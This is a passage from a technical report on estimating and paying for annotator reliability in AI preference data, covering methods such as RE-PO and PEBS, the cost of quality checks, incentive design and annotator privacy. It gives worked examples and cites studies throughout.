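With DPO, the push on the reward difference toward the recorded preference is w − p. Plain DPO always sets w to 1, so its push in this example would be 0.70. RE-PO reduces it to 0.49 for the annotator with η = 0.9 and to 0.09 for the one with η = 0.6. Whenever η is above one half, w is greater than p, so the push from that annotator's label shrinks but never reverses, even when w is near 0, which Cao and colleagues describe as flipping the direction of training. RE-PO reverses only the labels of annotators it estimates to be wrong more often than right.

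After each batch, the method moves each annotator's η towards the average weight of their labels. In the main experiments, every η starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way to the new average each time.

According to a theorem in the paper, these updates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The likelihood, as a function of η alone, has a single peak, at the true reliability. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a language model whose probabilities already match the true preferences exactly, and such a model would not need training on these labels.

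To test the theorem, Cao and colleagues trained a small model on copies of a dataset in which they had corrupted a known share of the labels, treating GPT-4o's choices as correct. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, both for one simulated annotator and for two with different error rates. The procedure can therefore recover the rate of artificially added errors. Human error rates are harder to estimate, because several annotators may share a habit, and the model may share it too.

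On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different language model as judge. The paper's largest gain, from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral, came from other data that has no annotator codes, so Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of a single "virtual annotator".

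That 7-point gain also depends on the starting value of η. It fell to about 2.5 points when η started at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9. Cao and colleagues highlight the setting that scored best on AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure, so a company that tries RE-PO on new data should expect a smaller gain.

### PEBS

RGPO and RE-PO ask whether an annotator chose the right response. When annotators give numerical ratings, they may also use the scale differently, and a generous rater isn't necessarily a poor one. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a straight line for each annotator:

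rating = offset + slope × reward + noise

The reward comes from one reward model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset says how generous the annotator is, and the slope says how far their ratings spread as the reward changes. Raj then applies shrinkage to each offset and slope. The share of the individual estimate that survives is:

τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the real variance between annotators (not the persistent disagreement τ used earlier), and V is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. In PRISM, τ² for the offsets is about 116, and the noise variance of a single rating is about 552. For an annotator with ten ratings, V is 55.2 and the share is 0.68. If those ratings average 15 points higher than expected, PEBS gives the annotator an offset of about 10. With 100 ratings, the offset would be about 14.

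Raj tested how well each approach predicted ratings that it had not seen, for 1,394 people in PRISM:

| Calibration | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One shared line | 25.52 |
| Individual lines, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Individual lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Individual lines with shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6 percent compared with one shared line. Shrinkage contributed only 0.4 points of that reduction, but it matters more for people who have given few ratings. With shrinkage, individual lines beat the shared line once a person had given five ratings. Without it, they only matched the shared line at about 20. At around three ratings, individual lines did worse than the shared line even with shrinkage.

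The gain also depends on how the test data is separated. It fell to 5.9 percent when Raj held out whole conversations, which is closer to predicting how someone will rate a new topic. Predictions got worse for 28.1 percent of annotators, probably including some who use the rating scale unusually and whose estimates the method pulled too far towards the average. Raj recommends checking the method's effect on annotators from minority groups.

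Adjusting only the offsets gave a 7.5 percent gain, so PEBS mostly learns which annotators give high scores. Knowing this doesn't help with comparisons, because an annotator's offset applies to both responses and cancels when we subtract one rating from the other. A positive slope can't change which response wins either. The reward model therefore picked the preferred response in 68.34 percent of pairs both before and after the correction.

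PEBS is most useful when different people rate different responses. Suppose a generous annotator with an offset of 15 rates response A at 80, and a strict one with an offset of −10 rates response B at 70. A has the higher raw score, but after subtracting the offsets, B leads by 80 to 65.

Raj also reports that relabeling the preference pairs with the corrected rewards and training a new policy on them raised pair accuracy by 12.9 points for Mistral-7B. Since the correction leaves the order of almost every pair unchanged, the improvement may come from replacing people's choices with the reward model's. Training another policy on labels from the uncorrected rewards would show whether it does.

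A company can correct for other habits in a similar way. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a 2019 model that estimates how strongly each annotator responds to features that should not matter, such as a response's position on the screen. The company could then leave out the position effect when it calculates the rewards, and keep the labels of people who tend to choose the response on the left.

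### Individual weights or one shared weight

To justify measuring each annotator, a company needs to know whether individual weights do better than one weight for everyone. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses a general form of the Crowd-BT formula that covers both cases. It replaces η with w, the probability that a label matches the true preference before the model's prediction is taken into account. Using the same w for every label gives a model with one error rate for the whole dataset, while using a separate w for each annotator gives Crowd-BT, which RE-PO applies to a language model. Luo and colleagues instead give each comparison its own w.

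Their analysis explains why single labels are hard to judge. Suppose a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, and we know the true reward difference between the two responses. The best possible rule for telling which it is will still be wrong 27 percent of the time when the difference is 1, and 5 percent when it is 3. Finding every reversed label in a large dataset would require reward differences that grow with the logarithm of its size, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons. Pooling an annotator's 300 labels gives much stronger evidence, which is a good argument in principle for giving each annotator a weight.

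In practice, nobody has isolated that benefit for training a language model:

| Method | Individual estimates | Test against one shared value |
|---|---|---|
| RGPO | A reliability score per annotator, or per label position on HelpSteer2 | None; it was compared with unweighted votes |
| RE-PO, largest gain | None; one reliability for all labels | Label smoothing, which gives all labels one fixed weight |
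| RE-PO on MultiPref | A reliability per annotator | None; it was compared with plain DPO |
| PEBS | An offset and a slope per annotator | One shared line, for predicting ratings |

Label smoothing treats every recorded preference as, say, 90 percent likely to be correct, regardless of the model's predictions. With DPO on Llama, it scored 41.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2, while RE-PO with one shared reliability scored 44.1 percent. So adjusting each label's weight according to the model's predictions can help even when all annotators have the same η. But label smoothing did better than RE-PO in some other combinations of method and model, such as SimPO on Llama, where it scored 48.1 percent and RE-PO scored 46.9 percent.

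Only PEBS directly compares individual values with shared ones, and it does so for predicting ratings. When Raj applied it to MultiPref, where annotators chose from a few ordered categories, it improved on a shared line by only 0.47 percent, although his formula had predicted 18 percent.

The language model experiments also share some limits. The policies in the main tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and noisy labels may harm larger models less. Automatic judges scored the answers, so the results don't show that the people whose preferences went into training would like the new answers better. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, although comparing two models on the same prompts removes part of the sampling error.

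A company could test individual weights on its own data with four training runs: no weights, one shared reliability, individual reliabilities, and individual reliabilities with the annotator codes randomly shuffled. If the shuffled version does as well as the real one, matching reliabilities to the right annotators isn't helping. The company should repeat each run with several random seeds and have people judge the results.

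### When agreement with the model sets reliability

RE-PO raises its estimate of an annotator's reliability when their labels match the language model's preferences and lowers it when they don't. This works if the model is mostly right, but if the model is biased, RE-PO lowers its estimates for the annotators whose labels could correct the bias.

Suppose the model prefers the longer response in every comparison, with 90 percent confidence, and is wrong in 30 percent of cases. Ines always picks the better response, so she agrees with the model 70 percent of the time. Her estimated reliability solves:

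0.70 = 0.9 × η + 0.1 × (1 − η)

This gives η = 0.75, although her true accuracy is 100 percent. Two colleagues who always pick the longer response agree with the model every time, so their η rises to 1 even though they are right only 70 percent of the time.

Now all three label a comparison in which the shorter response is better. The model gives Ines's choice, the shorter response, a probability of 0.1, so her label gets a weight of 0.25 and a push of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 towards that response. Each colleague's label gets a weight of 1 and a push of 0.10 towards the longer response. The net push is 0.05 towards the longer response, so the model's probability for the wrong answer rises further. Plain DPO would give Ines's label a push of 0.90 against her colleagues' combined 0.20, lowering the probability of the longer response from 90 percent towards 67 percent. The model would still favour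 the wrong response, but less strongly.

On MultiPref, RE-PO gave most annotators a reliability near 1 and a minority much lower values. Cao and colleagues see the minority as noisy annotators, but the estimates would look the same if some of them were people like Ines. The paper's examples of labels with very low weights are more convincing. In both, the recorded choice was a response that began with a plausible answer and then rambled about unrelated problems. However, Cao and colleagues give only these two examples, which they chose as illustrations. They acknowledge that RE-PO could fail if it started from a badly misaligned model, and report no sign of this in their experiments.

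Luo and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It keeps the full weight of every label that matches the model's prediction, including wrong ones, and reduces the weight of or reverses only labels that don't match. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows an expert's trust value to be negative, and is explicit that the initial reward determines whether training ends at the true ranking or its reverse.

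A company can avoid the circle by measuring reliability with evidence that doesn't involve the model. It could set each annotator's η from their score on reference questions that the current model gets wrong. Ines would score 100 percent on these questions and her colleagues 0. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, weights participants by how consistently they answer repeated questions. This protects minority views, but Ines's colleagues would also receive high weights because their preference for length is stable.

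*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well annotators can be expected to judge a given response. In a setting where feedback was likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference model gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

Before training, the company could check the weights by giving experts 100 comparisons whose labels received the lowest weights, without showing them the labels or the model's choice. If the experts mostly agree with the annotators, the weights are harmful. *E³mo-Bench* rightly describes its reliability values as estimates that depend on the model and the task, not as an independent measure of accuracy.

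### Redesigning the reward

Some faults lie in the question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate what people value from how closely they looked and what they choose by default. It writes the log odds of choosing a response as:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = attention × reward difference + default

When the cautious response wins 70 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 0.85. The cautious response might be better by 0.85, with annotators paying full attention and having no default. Or the direct response might be better by 1, with annotators having a default of 1.85 in favour of familiar medical warnings. The company has to ask a different question to distinguish these explanations, because collecting more labels of the same kind or training a larger reward model won't help.

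#### Allowing ties

If annotators can record ties, the company can train the reward model on them instead of dropping them as RGPO does. *E³mo-Bench* uses a model that adds a margin, m, which a response has to overcome to win:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − m)

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the combined probability that A or B wins. With m = 0.5, annotators call a tie 24 percent of the time when the rewards are equal, 11 percent when they differ by 2, and 2 percent when they differ by 4. A tie is therefore evidence that two responses are close in quality.

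#### Measuring the spread of opinion

A company may want its reward model to predict both people's average opinion of a response and how much they disagree about it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons between responses can't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the win rates unchanged. The solution is to also ask annotators two questions about individual responses, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

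Suppose "acceptable" corresponds to a reward of 0 and "good" to a reward of 1, and opinions follow a bell curve. If 84 percent of people find a response acceptable and 50 percent find it good, its rewards have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69 percent find a second response acceptable and 50 percent find it good, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A company could treat the second response with more care, since more people find it unacceptable.

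#### Splitting a vague criterion

Suppose the company interviews the annotators in the medication example and learns that the cautious majority reads "more helpful" as "safer for the user", while the direct minority reads it as "answers the question". No weighting of these labels will produce a reward that matches what both groups mean by "more helpful".

The company could replace the question with three: which response is more accurate, which is more careful about risks, and which answers more directly. It would allow ties on each. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), DeepMind did something similar in 2022, when its researchers asked annotators whether responses broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. That year, Anthropic instead mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

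Suppose that in a pilot, 95 percent of annotators pick the cautious response as more careful and 95 percent pick the direct one as more direct, while accuracy is usually a tie. The two groups then see the responses in the same way and differ only in which quality matters more. The company can train one reward for care and another for directness. An agreement of 95 percent corresponds to a reward difference of about 3, so if c is the importance of care, the cautious response's overall lead is:

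3 × c − 3 × (1 − c) = 6c − 3

With c = 0.9, the cautious response leads by 2.4 and wins 92 percent of the time. With c = 0.1, the direct response wins just as often. The old single reward gave the cautious response a lead of 0.85, which corresponds to c = 0.64. Nobody at the company had chosen that balance, and it suited neither group.

The company can now set c openly. It might use 0.9 by default for questions about medication and a lower value when a user asks for a direct answer and the question involves no urgent danger. Accuracy would count fully in every case.

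The company could instead train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. If a tenth of the comparisons concern medication, the 60 annotators who prefer direct answers will have given about 1,800 labels on the topic. That may be enough to adjust a shared reward model, but it is not much for training a new one. The company would also have to guess which group each user belongs to. It could avoid guessing by training a separate reward for each aim, such as carefulness or directness, because users can say what kind of answer they want. Group rewards make more sense when people disagree about what counts as careful or direct, as people in different countries or professions may.

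Before relabelling everything, the company should test the three questions on annotators who weren't in the pilot. On the old question, two randomly chosen annotators agreed about medication 58 percent of the time. If the new annotators agree on care and on directness about 90 percent of the time, the company can buy new labels for the medication topic only. If agreement stays near 58 percent, the new questions are as vague as the old one and need rewriting.

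## What checking costs, and paying for accurate work

Every reliability estimate takes time that annotators could have spent on new comparisons. A company also has to pay the experts who write reference questions, the analysts who compute the estimates and the people who review disputed cases. It can save money by checking less, or it can tie pay to the results of the checks so that careless work earns less. But annotators whose pay depends on a score have a reason to raise it without working more accurately.

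### The bill for the running example

Toloka reported that a comparison with a written justification takes at least 10 minutes, so the 60,000 labels would take at least 10,000 hours. Published prices are scarce. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) mentions a vendor that charged $6.12 per worker per hour. This price is old and covers general labelling, so the hours below are a better guide than the dollar amounts.

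| Check | Labels | Hours | Cost at $6.12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reference questions per annotator | 3,000 (5 percent extra) | 500 | $3,060 |
| 100 reference questions per annotator | 20,000 (33 percent extra) | 3,333 | $20,400 |
| 30 repeats per annotator | 6,000 (10 percent extra) | 1,000 | $6,120 |
| Second and third labels on every comparison | 40,000 (already in the 60,000) | 6,667 | $40,800 |

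Advice on the number of reference questions varies. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number should equal the square root of the number of labels a person gives, or about 17 for 300 labels. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating a product's price. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which used crowdworkers to check the output of a data-mining tool, cites a recommendation of 10 to 20 percent of all items, or 33 to 75 questions added to each annotator's 300 ordinary labels. It also describes putting one test question in each batch and withholding pay for the whole batch if the annotator gets it wrong. An annotator who is 85 percent accurate would lose the pay for 15 percent of their batches through ordinary mistakes.

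Writing the questions takes expert time. If three experts label each candidate question and all agree on half of them, 15 usable questions take 90 expert labels, or 15 hours at ten minutes per label.

Wrongly dismissing annotators costs money too. In the earlier example with 20 weak annotators, the company flagged about 13 of them and 11 good ones. If training a replacement takes eight hours, replacing the 11 good annotators wastes 88 hours. Reading each flagged person's work for an hour would take 24 hours and could prevent most of that waste.

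Stable codes for annotators require no extra labels, but the vendor has to agree to keep and supply them. Analysis is mostly a fixed cost, since the same script can process 60,000 labels or 600,000.

### Partial overlap

Overlap is the most expensive item, so it is also where the company can save most. It could collect one label for most comparisons and three for a random tenth:

18,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 3 = 24,000 labels

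This is 60 percent less than full overlap. Alternatively, the original 60,000 labels would now cover 50,000 comparisons instead of 20,000.

Partial overlap makes the accuracy estimate for each person less precise. With 200 annotators, each gives 120 labels, only 30 of them on shared comparisons. An accuracy calculated from those 30 has a margin of error of about 0.19, compared with 0.06 under full overlap, so it is about as imprecise as a score on 15 reference questions.

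The company also loses the benefit of voting. If annotators are right 84 percent of the time and err independently, about 2,900 of the 18,000 single labels will be wrong. A majority vote of three annotators would be wrong on only about 1,200 of the 18,000 comparisons. A reward model can average out some of the extra errors, especially if the company spends the savings on more comparisons.

The company can measure annotators better by having more people label each of fewer shared comparisons. If ten people label each of 600 comparisons, the overlap still uses 6,000 labels, but the margin falls from 0.19 to 0.15 because nine peers are a steadier standard than two. The 1,400 comparisons that leave the overlap need one label each, bringing the total to 25,400. The company could also hire 80 annotators instead of 200. Each would again give 300 labels, 75 of them on shared comparisons, for a margin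 of about 0.12. But 80 people hold fewer points of view than 200, and 600 shared comparisons leave only a few for each topic.

Each saving rules out some estimates altogether:

| Saving | Labels saved | What the company can no longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on only a tenth of comparisons | 36,000 | How opinion splits on any one of the other comparisons |
| No overlap | 40,000 | Peer agreement, and any accuracy calculated from it |
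| No repeats | 6,000 | Self-consistency, and persistent disagreement, τ |
| No reference questions | 3,000 | Reference accuracy, and errors that all annotators share |
| No stable codes | None | Anything about an individual, including changes over time |

### Paying for effort the buyer can't see

Economists call the relation between the company and an annotator a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful work, but the annotator (the agent) has to make the effort, and the company sees only the labels.

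Take an annotator who earns $1 a label, values their time at $6 an hour and cares only about money. Judging 300 comparisons carefully takes 50 hours. Clicking at random takes 5, which saves time worth $270. The company offers a bonus for getting at least 12 of 15 reference questions right. A careful annotator with an accuracy of 0.85 has an 82.3 percent chance of earning it, and a random clicker has a 1.8 percent chance. Care pays only if the bonus is at least:

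270 / (0.823 − 0.018) = $335

That is more than the $300 of ordinary pay. The prospect of losing future work may therefore matter more than any bonus a company would realistically offer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem for preference data. Their annotator chooses how attentive to be, on the same scale t from 0 to 1 as in the model of ordinary users. The company announces how it will pay, the annotator picks the t that suits them best, and the company then checks n comparisons and pays accordingly. The two sides want different things:

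Annotator's payoff = satisfaction from pay − effort

Company's payoff = value of the labels − pay

Annotators dislike uncertain pay because each extra dollar brings them less satisfaction than the one before. Each increase in attentiveness takes more effort than the last. Annotators turn down the work if they expect to do better elsewhere.

The company observes only how many checks the annotator passes. The probability of passing one is:

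P(pass) = (1 + c × t) / 2

Here c measures how informative the check is. In an expert check, the annotator passes by matching an expert's label. If attentive annotators and the expert each pick the better response 70 percent of the time, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully attentive annotator passes 58 percent of these checks, barely more than the 50 percent for an annotator who guesses at random. In a repeat check, the annotator passes by giving the same label twice. If attentive annotators contradict themselves 1 percent of the time, c is 0.98 and they pass 99 percent of checks.

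Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 samples per annotator on three public datasets. They consider this infeasible to do every week, so they recommend repeats.

Repeats lose this advantage if choices split 70–30 because each person wavers, rather than because people firmly disagree. Attentive annotators would then pass only 58 percent of repeat checks, the same rate as for expert checks. In the main simulations, attentive annotators contradict themselves 1 percent of the time, and the highest rate the researchers try is 10 percent.

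### Bonuses and proportional pay

The company could pay a bonus to anyone who passes enough checks, or it could make pay rise in proportion to the share passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company sees attentiveness directly. As the number of checks grows, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to:

Bonus: 1 / √(I × n × log n)

Proportional pay: 1 / (I × n)

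The information in one check, I, equals c² / (1 − c²t²). At t = 0.9, I is 4.3 for the repeats above and 0.026 for the expert checks, so one repeat provides as much information as 165 expert checks. Going from 15 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall by about 70 percent with a bonus and 85 percent with proportional pay, if these rates hold with so few checks. The rates alone don't determine which scheme is cheaper for a given number of checks.

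Bonuses improve slowly because annotators adapt to them. Suppose the bonus requires 85 passes out of 100, and c = 1. An annotator with t = 0.9 passes each check with probability 0.95 and is almost certain to get the bonus. If they ease off to t = 0.8, they still get it 96 percent of the time. A more accurate test lets annotators safely work closer to the threshold. Some risk of missing the bonus always remains, so the company has to raise pay to compensate.

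Annotators who cared only about their average pay would need no such compensation, and proportional pay would then reach the ideal with any number of checks. But uninformative checks require steep incentives. With c = 0.16, pay has to rise six times as fast with the share of checks passed as with c = 0.98. Base pay might even have to be negative, so annotators who failed would owe the company money.

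No annotators took part in this research. The simulations used existing datasets and assumed formulas for effort and satisfaction. The model also leaves out an easy way to earn a consistency bonus, which is to always pick the longer response.

### An experiment with reference questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a bonus based on reference questions. The company estimates annotators' attentiveness from their answers and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The shortfall shrinks at the same rate as for the bonus above.

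They conclude that a good test question looks like the rest of the work and has an answer that is certain. They suggest using a few dozen questions, up to about a hundred. To find them cheaply, a company can select the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident and have experts check those. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. Without the expert check, annotators could be penalised for answering correctly where the model is confidently wrong.

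This team recruited 90 real annotators on Prolific. Each judged which response was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were tests, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both tests right. For 45 people, the tests were ordinary-looking reference questions. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven, failed a test | Gap |
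|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking questions | 92.2 percent | 81.1 percent | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3 percent | 83.3 percent | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions identify careful annotators better. But the two gaps differ by about 4 points, and with so few people the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points. Two questions are also a weak test, since someone clicking at random passes both a quarter of the time. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder.

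Other evidence on pay is mixed. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that early studies found no effect of pay on quality, while later ones found improvements on tasks where extra effort helps. In their own experiment, Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The researchers tried bonuses after the task, higher pay for photographs with more faces, two ways of dividing up the work, and reference questions with feedback on workers' answers. Only the reference questions with feedback improved quality. Adding warnings and bonuses to the feedback improved quality further, so bonuses may work better when people can see what they got wrong. When the task is judging preferences, though, annotators could learn from such feedback to copy the experts' taste.

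### Annotators with an AI assistant

Paying for accuracy becomes expensive when annotators can copy an accurate AI assistant. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider an assistant that is wrong with probability p. An annotator who copies it is right with probability 1 − p, so even perfect checking raises accuracy by only p.

If checking a comparison takes effort that the annotator values at 50 cents, the payment for each correct answer has to be at least $0.50 / p, where p is the probability that the assistant is wrong. That is $10 when the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time and $50 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero for any payment rule based only on accuracy, including rules that use ordinary reference questions or agreement with peers.

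They propose planting comparisons on which the assistant is wrong and paying annotators a bonus for catching the error. If 5 percent of comparisons are planted and each catch earns $10, checking is worth an average of 50 cents per comparison, no matter how accurate the assistant is on the others. This incentive costs the company about 50 cents per comparison, instead of $10 or $50.

The method works only if annotators can't recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the assistant's output, which is easy but may produce unnatural errors, or reusing its past mistakes, which look natural but are limited. A company can't alter the output of a chatbot that annotators use privately, so it would have to find comparisons that the chatbot gets wrong.

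### How incentives spoil the measure

Annotators can learn to spot reference questions, especially if the company uses the same few for everyone. In the running example, ten annotators who compare notes will find that they all saw the same 15 questions. An ordinary comparison goes to only three people, so if one of the ten saw it, the chance that at least one of the other nine also did is about 9 percent.

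For each reference question to appear no more often than an ordinary comparison, the company would need 1,000 of them, each shown to three people. At the earlier rate of agreement between experts, writing them would take 6,000 expert labels. A cheaper way to catch annotators who recognise the reference questions is to compare their accuracy on those questions with how often they agree with their peers. Someone who recognises the reference questions and clicks randomly on everything else may have a reference accuracy of 85 percent but will agree with their peers only half the time.

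Paying for peer agreement encourages annotators to guess the majority's answer. In the medication example, where 70 percent prefer cautious answers, an annotator who prefers direct ones would match a random peer about 30 percent of the time by answering honestly and 70 percent of the time by choosing the cautious response. If the whole minority switched, agreement on medication would rise from 58 to 100 percent. The company would think its annotators had become more reliable, but some would be hiding their views because of how it paid them.

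The company should therefore tie bonuses only to questions with a clear answer and tell annotators that their opinions on contested topics don't affect their pay. Where evidence can settle a question, it could also reward annotators for supplying it, as in the contracts that *Brave New Data* (2026) analyses. The audit also needs some checks that never affect pay, such as an expert review of a random sample of each person's ordinary labels. If scores on the paid tests rise but the review results don't, annotators have probably learned the tests.

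## Privacy and the rights of the annotators who are measured

To estimate an annotator's reliability, a company has to link that person's labels over weeks or months. The same link can expose what the person believes. Suppose that on each of 20 comparisons about religion, 65 percent of religious annotators prefer the response that is more sympathetic to faith, and 35 percent of other annotators do. If half the annotators are religious, one label for the sympathetic response raises the probability that its author is religious from 50 to 65 percent. For someone who picks the sympathetic response in 13 of the 20 comparisons, the odds are:

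(0.65 / 0.35)¹³⁻⁷ = 41 to 1

That is a probability of 98 percent, if the labels are independent within each group. Combining the 20 labels in this way requires the link, and so does calculating the annotator's peer agreement or self-consistency.

### How worker IDs led to names

Amazon's Mechanical Turk identifies each person by a 14-character worker ID, which people long assumed was anonymous. In 2013, researchers from six universities showed that Amazon used the same ID for a person's activity on its other services. According to UT Austin News' *Amazon’s Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013), a web search for a worker ID often turned up the person's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases their name and photograph.

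Matt Lease, one of the researchers, reported the problem to Amazon. Its staff replied that the company was unlikely to break the link and would probably try to make people on the platform more aware of it. In his announcement, *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (2013), Lease advised researchers not to post worker IDs online and mentioned that some workers had asked them not to. Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance* (2020) still described worker IDs as linked to people's Amazon profiles and purchases.

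Publishing a reliability estimate next to such an ID attaches a judgement of someone's work to their name. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2015 paper that ranked its crowdworkers in a figure and identified them by worker ID, so a future client could have looked up the lowest-ranked workers.

### Why a pseudonym does not make data anonymous

A pseudonym is a code that replaces a worker ID but still links all of a person's labels. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a tool that makes this replacement in the files researchers download. Shmueli and colleagues add that nobody should be able to convert the codes back to worker IDs.

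Some common methods fail that test. If a team creates pseudonyms by running worker IDs through a public hash function, anyone with a list of IDs can run the same function and look for matches. Mechanical Turk had about 500,000 workers in 2013, and an ordinary computer could check that many IDs in about a second. Random codes are safer, as long as the team destroys the table linking them to worker IDs or stores it separately.

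Even random codes don't help if the rest of the record points to one person. Suppose a company publishes each annotator's age band, gender, country, education and religion. With 5 age bands, 2 genders, 5 countries, 4 levels of education and 5 religions, there are 1,000 possible combinations. If 200 annotators were spread evenly over them, the probability that nobody else shared a given annotator's combination would be:

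(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁹⁹ = 0.82

Real people cluster in the common combinations, so fewer than 82 percent would be unique, but those who were unique would often belong to minorities. Although a unique record doesn't contain a name, a colleague or relative who knows that someone worked on the project could find that person's record and read all 300 of their labels.

Other data that help an audit also add to the risk. Timestamps can reveal fatigue, but they also show when a person works. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information, by judgement rather than measurement, as low for factual labelling, medium for subjective labels and evaluations, and high when people write their own text. By that rating, asking annotators to justify each comparison in writing raises the risk from medium to high.

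### What public datasets release

Three public preference datasets made different choices about what to release:

| Dataset | What it releases about annotators | What outsiders can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | A code for each annotator, with their individual labels | Peer agreement and a confusion matrix for each annotator |
| PRISM | A code for each participant, with demographic answers they agreed to share | How each person uses the rating scale, and differences between groups |
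| HelpSteer2 | Individual labels without annotator codes | Agreement on each item, but no one's reliability |

PRISM carries the greatest risk of the three, because many of its conversations concern values or controversial subjects and it averages only 20 participants per country. Participants' consent matters, but people who agree to share their age and religion may not realise how much more others could learn from their linked ratings. A consent form could explain this with an example like the one about religion above.

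HelpSteer2 protects annotators better, but it doesn't let outsiders estimate any individual annotator's reliability. A compromise would be to release annotator codes for comparisons on ordinary topics and remove them from comparisons about politics, religion or health. Outsiders could then find careless annotators, though they could no longer tell whether disagreement on those topics came from annotators' stable views.

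### Protections and their price in accuracy

A company can give each annotator a new pseudonym for every project. *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, describes a method from earlier research that this protects against, in which the buyer runs a series of surveys and gradually pieces together people's identities. However, the company then has to measure each annotator's accuracy from scratch in every project. With 15 reference questions in each of four projects, an annotator who is 85 percent accurate has a margin of error of 0.18 in each project, against 0.09 if the company could pool all 60 answers. The vendor could keep the record linking the pseudonyms and pass on only the pooled score.

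New pseudonyms also fail if two projects share enough contested comparisons. If they share 30, an annotator who repeats 90 percent of their labels will match their own earlier record on about 27. If two different annotators agree on 60 percent of such comparisons, the probability that any of the 199 others matches that well is only about 6 percent.

A deletion date limits how long the link exists. The company could delete the codes after the audit and keep the labels for training, but it could then no longer investigate faults discovered later. It should keep the codes until the appeal period ends, because annotators can't contest a score once the evidence for it is gone.

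Publishing scores without labels hides what people said about sensitive topics. But outsiders can't check the scores or find out whether a low one belongs to someone with a minority view. They may also be able to work out more than the company intended. If ten annotators have an average accuracy of 0.80, and the average is 0.82 after one of them leaves, the person who left had an accuracy of:

10 × 0.80 − 9 × 0.82 = 0.62

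Publishing averages only for fixed groups prevents this subtraction, but it also hides bad work. Adding one random clicker to nine annotators lowers the group's average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.815. With 15 reference questions each, the group's margin of error is about 0.06, so the drop would be hard to notice.

#### Adding noise

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a published number can give away. The publisher adds random noise so that changing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S:

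P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as probable with one version of the record as with the other.

The usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the largest change that one record can make to the published number, divided by ε. In a score based on 15 reference questions, one answer can change the result by 1/15. With ε = 1:

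scale = (1/15) / 1 = 0.067

95 percent of the noise lies within 0.067 × ln(20) = 0.20

An annotator who got 10 of 15 right has a score of 0.67, but after noise is added to protect privacy, the published score could easily be anything from 0.47 to 0.87. This noise is about as large as the existing sampling error. With 300 labels, the same protection would add noise of only about 0.01.

This protects each answer but not the annotator, whose overall score remains visible. To hide a person's entire record, the noise has to cover the largest change that record could make to the published result. An individual score can change from 0 to 1, so at ε = 1 the noise would be about ±3, and the published score would be useless however many labels the person had given. In an average over 200 annotators, one person can change the result by only 1/200, so the noise shrinks to about ±0.015. Differential privacy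 is therefore useful for publishing results about a pool, a topic or a supplier, but it can't hide an annotator while showing how reliable that annotator is.

The privacy loss also adds up with each release. If the company publishes a new average with ε = 1 every week for six weeks, the total ε is 6, and the limit on the ratio of probabilities rises from 2.7 to about 400.

None of these methods protects annotators from the company that holds the original data. Annotators depend on the law and their contracts for that protection.

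### Data protection law in the European Union

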